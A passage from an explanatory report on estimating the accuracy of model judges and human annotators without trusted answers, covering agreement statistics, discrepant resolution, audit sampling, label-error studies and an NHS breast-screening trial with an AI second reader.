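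Judges can also contradict each other. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that two judges who disagree about an answer can't both be perfect, whatever the truth is. If they disagree on 23 out of 100 yes/no cases, they have made at least 23 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy is at most 88.5%. The annotators' answer key can count as one of the judges. A disagreement then shows that the model or the key is wrong, but not which one is. If they agree on everything, they may both be right or both have made the same mistakes.

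### Estimating accuracy from agreement among three judges

In the report's first example, a 95% accurate model and an 80% accurate annotator agreed on 77% of cases. They would agree just as often if their accuracies were swapped, so the agreement rate between two judges doesn't show which is better, but adding a third judge can.

Suppose that half the cases are yes, that each judge is equally accurate on yes and no cases, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Let *a*₁ be the model's accuracy, and *a*₂ and *a*₃ the accuracies of annotators A and B. In this notation, the earlier formula for agreement is

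agreement₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Let *c*₁₂ = 2 × agreement₁₂ − 1, which is 0 for judges who agree half the time and 1 for judges who always agree. Multiplying out gives

*c*₁₂ = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

The other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying the two values that involve the model and dividing by the third cancels both annotators' accuracies:

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

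Suppose the model agrees with annotator A on 77% of cases and with annotator B on 72.5%, and the annotators agree with each other on 65%. Then *c*₁₂ is 0.54, *c*₁₃ is 0.45 and *c*₂₃ is 0.30, so

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81

The square root is 0.9, so the model is 95% accurate. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any correct answers, gives 80% for annotator A and 75% for annotator B.

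The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the model 5% accurate and the annotators 20% and 25%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so the method still has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

The calculation goes wrong if judges share mistakes. Suppose both annotators tend to miss the same sarcastic insults, which raises their agreement from 65% to 75% without changing their accuracy. The model's mistakes remain independent of theirs. Then *c*₂₃ is 0.50, and the model's estimated accuracy falls to 85%.

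| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent mistakes | Estimate when the annotators share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Annotator A | 80% | 80% | 89% |
| Annotator B | 75% | 75% | 82% |

Annotator A now appears better than the model. Dividing the model's formula by annotator A's shows why:

(2*a*₁ − 1) / (2*a*₂ − 1) = *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃

The method ranks the model above annotator A if the model agrees with annotator B more often than A does. At first, the model agreed with B 72.5% of the time and A agreed with B 65% of the time. The shared mistakes raised A's agreement with B to 75%, which reversed the ranking.

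The opposite happens when two of the three judges are models with shared mistakes. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and an annotator is 90% accurate. Each model agrees with the annotator on 74% of cases, but because the models make many of the same mistakes, they agree with each other on 90%. The formula then estimates that the models are 95% accurate and the annotator 77%. If the second model were an exact copy of the first, the formula would estimate that both models were perfect. This is a practical risk, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges accept other models' wrong answers when they make the same mistakes themselves.

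### More judges and more complicated errors

Real judges may make one kind of mistake more often than another, and tasks can have more than two possible answers. The usual method for such cases comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the method estimates how common each true answer is and how often each judge gives one answer when another is correct. The method assumes that, for any true answer, the judges' mistakes are independent of one another.

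The method typically starts with the majority vote as its guess for each answer. It estimates each judge's error rates as if those guesses were right, then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. A judge who disagrees with the majority can therefore be counted as right, but only if the majority's answers are accurate enough overall to show which judges are reliable.

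In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two judges can be enough if there are two groups of cases with different shares of true yes answers. Within each group, the two judges can answer yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes or no–no. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent numbers, six in total. The six unknowns are two error rates for each judge and the true share of yes answers in each group. The method requires each judge to have the same error rates in both groups. For instance, a model and an annotator could judge comments from a hostile forum and a friendly one, but the estimates would be wrong if abuse were harder to spot on the friendly forum.

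We often can't tell from the data whether these assumptions hold. With three judges and one group, the method estimates seven unknowns from seven independent numbers, so it can usually fit the data exactly even if the judges share mistakes. More judges supply more data, but different assumptions about shared mistakes can still fit the same data equally well and give different accuracy estimates, according to work by Albert and Dodd cited in Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

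Subtil and colleagues explain why medical tests can make the same mistakes. Two tests may detect the same substance, or both may find severe cases easily and miss mild ones. The second cause applies to many kinds of judgement because some cases are harder than others, so two annotators who have never met may both miss sarcasm. Tests can also make opposite mistakes, for example if each detects a different form of the disease, and they then agree less often than independent tests would.

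Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On one dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote of the models. Kohli attributes the method's worse result to mistakes that the models shared. Even when all nine models agreed on an answer in this dataset, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On another dataset, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly better than the majority vote, by 89.5% to 88.7%.

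These estimates are most convincing when the judges work from different information. If one judge reads an X-ray, another uses a blood test and a third examines the patient, they are less likely to make the same mistake. Researchers can also recalculate the result assuming different amounts of shared error. In the example above, the model no longer ranks above annotator A once the annotators' agreement reaches 72.5%, so a researcher would need good reason to think that shared mistakes had neither hidden nor created the difference.

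### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test for projects that have several annotators but no trusted answers. It works as follows:

1. At least three annotators label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 cases, and the model labels it too.
2. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, case by case, whether the model or that annotator matches more of the remaining annotators.
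3. The researcher calculates the share of cases in which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share in which the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers.
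5. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for the fact that several tests give more chances of a false positive.
6. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. Results could vary within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

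The comparison in the second step is closely related to the ranking rule for three judges, since both measure whether the model or an annotator agrees better with someone else. It can therefore identify the better judge when mistakes are independent. Suppose that three annotators are each 80% accurate on yes/no questions and a model is always right. The model agrees with the other two annotators better than a given annotator does when that annotator is wrong and the other two are right, in about 13% of cases. It does worse only when all three annotators are wrong, in about 1% of cases, and ties with the given annotator in the rest.

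Now suppose the annotators are still 80% accurate but share a misconception that makes all three wrong in 15% of cases, while their remaining mistakes are independent. The perfect model now scores better than a given annotator in about 4% of cases and worse in about 15%. It would probably fail with an allowance of 0.1. It might pass with an allowance of 0.2, but so might a much less accurate model that had learned the misconception.

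The test therefore measures how close a model is to other annotators. Closeness is evidence of better judgement only if the annotators don't share many mistakes that the model avoids. Calderon and colleagues recognise this and say that researchers who want to show that a model outperforms people should replace the other annotators with known correct answers and remove the allowance.

### Two models agree, but two people don't

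Mao's astronomy pilot shows that agreement between models can be misleading. Seven judges labelled the same 90 research questions by whether later papers had answered them, partly addressed them, raised them without answering, or not addressed them at all. Five judges were language models, the sixth was a non-expert and the first author of the system under test, and the seventh was a professional annotation team. Neither human judge knew which system had produced a question or how the models had labelled it.

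Mao measured agreement with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label to 67 of the 90 questions, or 74%. Their kappa was 0.60, which implies they would have matched on about 36% by chance. The two human judges matched on fewer than half the questions, with a kappa of 0.17.

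Each model had a kappa of just 0.21 with the professional team and 0.02 with the non-expert. A developer who checked one model only against the other would have missed this and might have concluded that both were fairly reliable. If every question has one correct label, the models' 23 disagreements mean that their average accuracy was at most 87%. Their agreement doesn't set a minimum, because they could have given the same wrong label to most of the other 67 questions.

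Models can agree because they share a habit. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had an even higher kappa, 0.71, but they labelled only two and four questions as answered, compared with 25 for GPT-4.1. Mao suggests that both defaulted to cautious labels. This explanation fits Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because they used all the labels, but they may still have learned similar ideas about what "answered" means from similar training data. The label names influenced GPT-4.1. When Mao replaced them with neutral codes but kept the definitions, the model's new labels had a kappa of only 0.57 with its earlier ones.

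The people's disagreement doesn't show that the models were wrong, either. Mao thinks the main problem was the categories, which left judges to decide how much progress counted as addressing a question. The non-expert labelled 9 questions as not addressed, while the professional team labelled 24 that way. This looks like a rule defect, and the models may have applied the vague rules more consistently than the people did. But when the rules allow several reasonable readings, two models that choose the same one aren't necessarily more correct than two people who choose different ones.

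Mao still trusts some comparisons between systems because three of the models, each used as a judge, never reversed the order of any pair of systems in the main findings. They did sometimes score both systems at zero. For the next version, Mao proposes using fewer categories with conditions people can check, and measuring how well people agree on the categories before scoring any model against their labels.

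## Which cases must an audit review to tell model errors from label errors?

An audit must review the cases where the model and the annotators disagree and a random sample of the cases where they agree. The disagreements show which side is right more often. Auditors need the sample of agreements to estimate how many mistakes the two sides share, because they can't measure either side's accuracy without that number. An audit also needs a *reviewer*, the person, panel or system that rules on a case after the model and the annotator have judged it.

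### Reviewing only the disagreements

An audit that reviews only the disagreements can't find a mistake that the model and the annotators both made, because it treats every agreement as correct. In medical testing, the practice of reviewing only the disagreements to save time, correcting the wrong labels, and scoring again is called *discrepant resolution*.

The FDA's 2007 guidance includes an example that compares a new test with an older one in 220 patients. The reference standard shows who really has the condition.

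| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. Under discrepant resolution, a laboratory would apply the reference standard only to the other nine. The new test is right about eight of them, so the laboratory would change the older test's results for those eight to match, and the apparent agreement would rise to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests are also wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agree, so the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%.

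The distortion is worse for patients who have the condition. The new test missed 7 of those 51 patients, so its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition whom it detects, is 86.3%. The older test also missed six of those seven, so discrepant resolution counts them as healthy. In the revised results, the new test appears to miss only 1 of 46 patients, a sensitivity of 97.8%.

*Specificity*, the share of people without the condition who test negative, changes much less in this example, from 99.4% to 100%. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes a claim that the change is generally small. It is small here because only one healthy patient tested positive on both tests. If both tests reacted to the same harmless substance, they would share many false positives, and discrepant resolution would count them all as correct.

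Reviewing only the disagreements raises apparent accuracy even if the reviewer decides at random. Suppose two tests disagree on 40 of 1,000 samples, so the new test scores 96% against the older one, and a technician settles the 40 disputes by tossing a coin. About 20 tosses will favour the new test. The technician changes those 20 older results, and the new test's score rises to 98%. The FDA makes the same point about coin flips, noting that this kind of revision can only turn disagreements into agreements. If the technician also tossed a coin for each of the 960 agreements, the new test's score would fall to about 50%, as expected when the standard is random.

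Researchers still publish revised scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes follow-up tests on 62 discrepant results. The tests left 34 unresolved, but the study reports that positive percent agreement, the share of the comparison method's positives that the new test also found, "improved to 95.3%" afterward. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the findings of its discrepancy investigation but leaves the performance figures unchanged.

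The FDA suggests applying the reference standard either to a random subset of all cases, or to every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. It also says that the reviewer must be a reference standard, and that rerunning either original test gives no useful information about performance. By the same reasoning, a developer can't settle a disagreement by asking the model again or by passing the case to another annotator who is likely to make the same mistakes.

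### A worked audit

Suppose that a model and a platform's annotators have each judged whether 10,000 comments break the rules. They agree on 8,500 and disagree on 1,500. A reviewer, who we assume for now is always right, examines 300 disagreements and 400 agreements, all chosen at random. The model is right in 180 of the disagreements, and the annotators are right in the other 120. In the agreements, both are right 380 times and wrong 20 times.

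Each reviewed disagreement represents 5 comments (1,500/300), and each reviewed agreement represents 21.25 (8,500/400). Multiplying the counts from the review by these weights gives an estimate for all 10,000 comments.

| | Reviewed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree, model right | 180 | 900 |
| Disagree, annotators right | 120 | 600 |
| Agree, both right | 380 | 8,075 |
| Agree, both wrong | 20 | 425 |

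The model is right about 8,975 comments, or 89.75%, and the annotators are right about 8,675, or 86.75%.

Other ways of scoring the same model give different results. It scores 85% against the original labels, which is too low because the developer counts all 1,500 disagreements as model errors. If the developer corrects the labels only for the disagreements, the model scores 94%, which is too high because the 425 mistakes that the model and the labels share count as correct. Adding up the reviewed cases gives 560 correct out of 700, or 80%, which is too low because disagreements make up 43% of the reviewed cases but only 15% of all cases. The FDA also warns against this last method, because the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity are wrong when the reviewer has seen a larger share of some kinds of case than of others.

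To write the estimate as a formula, let *D* be the share of all cases that are disagreements. Let *p* be the share of reviewed disagreements in which the model is right, and *q* the share of reviewed agreements in which both sides are right. Then

model's accuracy = (1 − *D*)*q* + *Dp*

annotators' accuracy = (1 − *D*)*q* + *D*(1 − *p*)

With *D* = 0.15, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.95, these give the same 89.75% and 86.75%.

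Another random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The variance of a proportion estimated from *n* cases is the proportion times its complement, divided by *n*, so the variance of the model's estimated accuracy is

(1 − *D*)² × *q*(1 − *q*)/400 + *D*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/300 = 0.000086 + 0.000018

The square root of the total variance is 0.0102, so the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.0 percentage points. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the agreements. Each reviewed agreement represents so many cases that finding one more or one fewer shared mistake changes the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points.

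### What the disagreements can show by themselves

Subtracting the annotators' accuracy from the model's leaves

gap = *D*(2*p* − 1)

The term for agreements cancels because cases on which the model and the annotators give the same answer don't affect the difference between their accuracies. In the example, that difference is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 2 × 0.15 × √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or about 1.7 points, so the model is probably between 1.3 and 4.7 points more accurate than the annotators. Discrepant resolution would put the model at 94% and the annotators at 91%. Both figures are 4.25 points too high, so the difference between them is still correct.

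In the example with 220 patients, the disagreements are enough to calculate how much more often the new test was right. It was right in eight of them and the older test in one, so the new test was right about seven more patients, or 3.2% of the total. The complete results confirm this difference (96.4% against 93.2%). The FDA guidance seems to contradict this, because it accepts that reviewing disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often but adds that "you cannot quantify how much more".

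The explanation is that the FDA is mainly concerned with sensitivity and specificity, which do depend on the cases where the tests agree. Among the nine disagreements, the new test found five patients with the condition whom the older test missed, and missed one whom the older test found, for a net gain of four. To get the difference in sensitivity, we divide four by the number of patients who have the condition, including those both tests missed. In the example, 51 patients had the condition and both tests missed six of them, so the difference is 7.8 percentage points (4/51). If both tests had missed 60 such patients, the nine disagreements would be the same, but the difference would be only 3.8 points (4/105).

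An audit must also review the agreements to estimate the ratio of two error rates. Among the disagreements, the older test made eight times as many mistakes as the new one. Over all 220 patients, the older test made 15 mistakes and the new one made 8, a ratio of less than two.

The gap also holds only for a similar mix of cases. The FDA repeats its example with four times as many healthy patients and the same error rates. Positive percent agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Calculated from the same figures, the gap in overall accuracy shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.2. A change in the mix can even reverse the ranking if one judge is better at spotting violations and the other is better at clearing harmless comments. An audit done during a wave of abuse may therefore be a poor guide to how the judges compare in an ordinary week.

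An auditor who cares about both kinds of mistake should therefore sample the two kinds of agreement separately. Suppose the 8,500 agreements consist of 500 comments that both sides call abusive and 8,000 that both call fine. A random sample of 400 would include only about 24 of the 500. And if just 2% of the 8,000 were really abusive, both sides would have missed 160 abusive comments, nearly a third as many as the 500 they flagged. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* proposes a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity, with approximate margins of error, when the reviewer has resolved only some of the cases. The method doesn't assume that the two tests err independently.

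### How many cases to review

The best way to divide the reviewer's time depends on what the auditor wants to know. The table shows the 95% margins for several ways of reviewing 700 of the 10,000 comments.

| Cases reviewed | Margin for the model's accuracy | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 700 chosen at random from all cases | 2.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 300 disagreements and 400 agreements | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
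| 200 disagreements and 500 agreements | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 700 disagreements | Can't be estimated | 1.1 points |

A purely random sample is simple and needs no weights, but in about 85% of it the model and the annotators would agree, and those cases don't help estimate the accuracy gap between them. It would take roughly 2,070 random cases to estimate the gap as precisely as the audit with 300 disagreements does. Reviewing only disagreements is the most efficient way to find out which of the two is more accurate, but it can't measure how accurate either one is.

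These margins apply if the auditor is using the 10,000 comments as a sample of the platform's future comments. If the auditor cares only about these 10,000, the margins are somewhat smaller, because the reviewer has already checked a fifth of the disagreements. The margin for the gap would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.7.

The number of disagreements an auditor must review depends on how one-sided they are. If the model is right in 75% of them, reviewing about 30 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For the same chance, the auditor needs about 195 if the model is right in 60%, and about 780 if it is right in 55%. The total number of cases hardly matters, so a company with ten million comments needs about as many reviews as one with 10,000, provided it chooses the cases at random.

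A small sample of agreements can give false reassurance. If the reviewer checks 100 agreements and finds no mistakes, the true rate of shared mistakes could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 250 of the 8,500 agreements. Finding no mistakes in 400 would lower that limit to about 0.75%, or 64 cases.

The auditor can estimate the model's accuracy more precisely with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily from agreements that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the model was unsure about 1,500 of the 8,500 agreements, and these contain 300 of the 425 shared mistakes. Reviewing 200 unsure agreements and 200 confident ones, and weighting each group by its size, would cut the margin of error from 2.0 points to 1.7. The reviewer must still check some confident agreements, because a shared bias can make both the model and the annotators confidently wrong.

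An auditor can review some kinds of disagreement more often than others, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the calculation accounts for that chance. Picking out the most striking disagreements, as No More Marking did with school essays, can reveal what sort of mistakes people make, but it can't show how often the model is right when it disagrees with them.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

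Reviewers make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether those mistakes favour one side. Suppose first that the reviewer is wrong about 10% of cases, whichever side is right. The model is right in 60% of the disagreements. The reviewer correctly sides with it in 54% of them (0.9 × 60%) and wrongly sides with it in another 4% (0.1 × 40%), so the model appears to be right in 58%. This shrinks the apparent gap from 3 points to 2.4. Like randomly flipped training labels, the reviewer's random mistakes can't reverse the gap unless the reviewer is wrong more than half the time.

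They distort the estimates far more in the agreement sample, where real mistakes are rare. Both sides are wrong in 5% of the agreements. The reviewer would notice 90% of those mistakes (4.5% of agreements), but would also object to 10% of the correct answers (9.5% of agreements). The rate of shared mistakes would therefore appear to be 14%, and the estimate of the model's accuracy would fall from 89.75% to 81.8%. About two-thirds of the apparent shared mistakes would be the reviewer's own errors. A careful second look at the cases the reviewer objected to could remove most of these false alarms, but it wouldn't find the few shared mistakes the reviewer missed.

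If the auditor knows the reviewer's error rate, they can reverse the calculation to recover the true rate of shared mistakes: (14% − 10%)/(1 − 0.2) = 5%. But the result is sensitive to the reviewer's error rate. Assuming 8% instead of 10% would raise the estimate from 5% to about 7%.

A reviewer who leans towards one side can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reviewer learned the task from the same manual as the annotators and shares one of their misconceptions. As a result, the reviewer wrongly sides with them in a quarter of the disagreements in which the model is right, but makes no other mistakes. The model then appears to win only 45% of the disagreements (0.75 × 60%). It appears to be 1.5 points less accurate than the annotators, when it is actually 3 points more accurate. The ranking reverses if the reviewer wrongly rejects more than one in six of the model's correct answers in the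 disagreements. A bigger sample doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without removing the reviewer's bias.

A reviewer who defers to the model causes the opposite mistake. If the model were right in only 40% of the disagreements, but the reviewer wrongly accepted its answer in a quarter of the other 60%, it would appear to be right in 55%. Hiding which answer came from the model can prevent this deference, but it doesn't correct a misconception that the reviewer shares with the model or the annotators.

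Some disagreements have no clear winner, because the rule is unclear or informed people differ. If the review form allows only "model right" or "annotator right", the reviewer has to guess. Suppose the reviewer sides with the model in 165 of the 300 disagreements and with the annotators in 105, and can't settle the remaining 30. Splitting those evenly gives the same gap as before, 3 points. Giving all 30 to the annotators reduces it to 1.5 points, and giving them all to the model raises it to 4.5. The model comes out ahead under all three splits, so the unsettled disagreements don't affect the ranking in this sample, though the auditor still has to allow for sampling error. Reporting the unsettled disagreements separately also shows how many come from unclear rules or differences of opinion rather than from annotator slips or model errors.

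### Label errors in tests of factual consistency

Published audits of language data have found many label errors, but they often reviewed only the examples where the model and the label disagreed. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets in which people had judged whether one text was factually consistent with another, such as a summary with its source article. They labelled 160 examples from each dataset by combining the answers of two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM2, to four differently worded prompts.

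Two of the researchers then judged the examples on which the models and the original labels differed. They worked independently, in random order and without seeing either answer, then discussed their disagreements. The discussion raised their rate of agreement from 75.7% to 93.2%. More than two-thirds of the changed judgments went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because one researcher had noticed a discrepancy that the other had missed.

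| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Wrong labels as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact-checking (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, so many of the models' apparent mistakes were label errors, and the models were more accurate than reported. GPT-4's accuracy, for example, was 73% on the original labels and 83% on the corrected ones. But the last column shows that the original labels were right in most of the disagreements in three of the four datasets. Overall, the labels were wrong in about 84 of 182 disagreements. By the formula for the gap, the labels were about 2 percentage points more accurate than the combined models. That difference is well within the margin of error,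 and there is no sign that the models were more accurate than the labels.

Reviewing only the models' most confident objections would have given a different impression. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong. But fewer than half of all the disputed labels were wrong, so the labels must have been right in most of the less confident disagreements. Reviewing confident objections first is therefore a quick way to find label errors, but a count of the errors found that way is little evidence of which side is more accurate overall.

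Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so their audit was a form of discrepant resolution. If the two researchers' rulings were right, the error rates in the table are minimums, because the labels may also contain mistakes that the models shared. The corrected model scores are probably too high for the same reason. The combined models agreed with the labels on about 72% of the examples. If both were wrong on 5% of those, the models' and the labels' true accuracy would each be about 3.6 points lower than it appears.

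However, the rise in scores was only partly automatic. Correcting only the disagreements can never lower the score of the combined models that identified them, but it can lower the score of a different model. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73% and from second place to eighth out of nine, perhaps because it had learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Other models may also have gained from sharing mistakes with GPT-4 and PaLM2.

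The same study gives evidence that annotators can agree on a wrong label. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd-workers to label 400 of the examples, with three workers per example. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. An audit that trusted unanimous answers would have missed all of these errors. These workers had little training, though, and better annotators would probably share fewer mistakes.

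Another dataset in the study, SummEval, avoids the problem because experts had already rated every case in it, regardless of whether the models and crowd-workers agreed. It contains 1,600 computer-written summaries, which crowd-workers and experts had scored from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and relevance. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with the experts' scores, compared with only 0.04 for the crowd-workers' scores. This is better evidence that models can judge more accurately than annotators, provided that the experts' ratings are the right target.

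### Label errors in arguments about the minimum wage

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller audit. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini had sorted 200 sentences about the minimum wage into arguments for it, arguments against it, and sentences that weren't arguments. The researchers reviewed all 46 sentences on which at least one of the models differed from the annotators. Because there were three possible answers, a model and the annotators could disagree and both be wrong.

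| | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the annotators | 31 | 35 |
| Annotators wrong, model right | 13 | 10 |
| Model wrong, annotators right | 17 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy on the original labels | 84.5% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy after correcting the disagreements | 91% | 87.5% |

The annotators were wrong in many of the disputes, but they were right more often than either model. When both sides can be wrong, the accuracy gap is the difference between their numbers of correct answers, divided by the total number of cases. GPT-4o was right in 13 disputes and the annotators in 17, so over all 200 cases GPT-4o was 2 percentage points less accurate. o3-mini was 5.5 points less accurate than the annotators. With so few disagreements, GPT-4o's deficit could easily be due to chance, and even o3-mini's isn't quite statistically significant.

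Many of the annotators' apparent errors may come from gaps in the labeling rules. GPT-4o did better than o3-mini largely because it more often answered "no argument". The researchers usually agreed with that answer when a sentence sounded argumentative but, out of context, didn't clearly support either side. An annotator who guessed the speaker's likely intention would have chosen a side, and both answers are reasonable unless the rules specify whether to guess. Pietroń and colleagues recommend that dataset creators publish their rules for such borderline sentences.

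They also say that it would be premature to treat 91% and 87.5% as the models' real accuracy, because they did not check the sentences on which the models and annotators agreed. They suspect that shared mistakes are very rare in those sentences, which are probably easier. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by checking a sample. The FDA noted in the 2003 draft of its guidance that when an audit needs to review a large share of the cases, it may be simpler to review them all. Here, that would have meant reading another 154 sentences.

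## Who should settle a disagreement, and what should they see?

A good reviewer has no stake in either answer, judges the case before seeing what the model and the annotator decided, and has evidence that the annotator lacked. The extra evidence is often the hardest to arrange. Reviewers with the same training and material as the annotators are likely to miss the same things, even when the model has found them. A large breast-screening study measured how much this can matter.

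### Disputed scans in breast screening

The UK's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a breast X-ray every three years. Two readers examine each scan and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a further review decides. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system made by Google replaces the second reader. The study used past scans of 50,000 women from two London centres, and excluded about 9%, mostly because the AI couldn't process them. Working in pairs, 22 readers carried out 8,732 reviews. One centre reviewed only disagreements, and the other reviewed every scan that either reader wanted to recall.

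The researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted a recall as correct if the woman was diagnosed with cancer in that time, rather than treating the reviewers' rulings as the truth. The table gives the share of women with cancer who were recalled. Before review, a recall by either reader counts.

| | Two people, before review | Two people, after review | Person and AI, before review | Person and AI, after review |
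|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening (352 women) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancer that surfaced between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity (women without cancer not recalled) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI's advantage was in the second and third rows, which cover cancers that the NHS missed at the time. Before review, a person and the AI together recalled about 124 of these 371 women, while two people recalled about 51. After review, the numbers were 31 and 21, so the lead shrank from 73 women to 10.

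With AI as the second reader, review also spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer from a recall, but it prevented about 117 recalls of women who had cancer or soon would. It avoided about 33 false alarms for each correct recall lost.

Studies that measure results before the review can therefore overstate what a model will achieve in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated that replacing the second reader with the same AI would increase cancer detection by 17.7%, but it counted detections before review. After review, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

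### Why the reviewers rejected correct recalls

The reviewers overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls. Only 13 were for cancers that the NHS had found at that screening, and the other 80 were for cancers that surfaced later. The AI had recalled about 105 women whose cancers surfaced later, so the reviewers rejected about 76% of those recalls. They also rejected 74% of its false alarms (2,307 of 3,124).

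When a cancer was hard to see, the reviewers rejected the AI's recall about as often as when there was no cancer. They kept nearly all the recalls for visible cancers and rejected about three-quarters of the rest. Nearly all of the rest were false alarms, so specificity rose sharply, but the reviewers also rejected most of the AI's early detections. They had little chance of telling the early detections from the false alarms, because they were looking at the same scans as the original readers, with similar training. And 93% of their reviews concerned women without cancer, so rejecting a doubtful recall was usually right.

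Some of the 93 rejections were also more reasonable than they seem. For 84 of these women, experts not involved in the reviews had marked where the cancer was. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reviewer who looked there and saw nothing suspicious was right about that spot. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 cases, and the cancer along with other areas in 20. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one but not another.

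Some of the recalls with wrong marks were probably luck. The AI recalled about 7% of women without cancer, and at that rate it would recall about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers by chance alone. A recall with a wrong mark could still have helped, because further tests might have found the cancer elsewhere in the breast. Kelly and colleagues found that when the AI recalled a woman whose cancer surfaced between screenings, it had marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58%. A review form should therefore cover the reason for a judgement as well as the judgement.

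Earlier scans may have misled the reviewers. The reviewers had an earlier scan for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% across all reviews involving AI. An area that hasn't changed in three years looks harmless, and the reviewers may have known that the AI didn't use earlier scans. The AI also gave no reasons or confidence scores for its marks.

The reviewers always knew which recalls came from the AI, so the study can't show how much they distrusted it. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though, because review also removed 59% of the correct recalls for later cancers when both readers were people, compared with 75% with the AI. The difference might reflect distrust, wrong marks, or that the AI's extra cancers were harder to see.

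Nobody would have known about these lost detections without long follow-up. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts for scans the AI had flagged as suspicious. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This is good evidence that the alerts were useful, but it can't show how many of the other 1,156 alerts were for women who had cancer.

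### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer should have no stake in the result. An annotator who rules on their own label has a reason to defend it, especially if they could lose work over a high error rate. A developer, or a company such as No More Marking that sells AI judging, also has a reason to side with the model.

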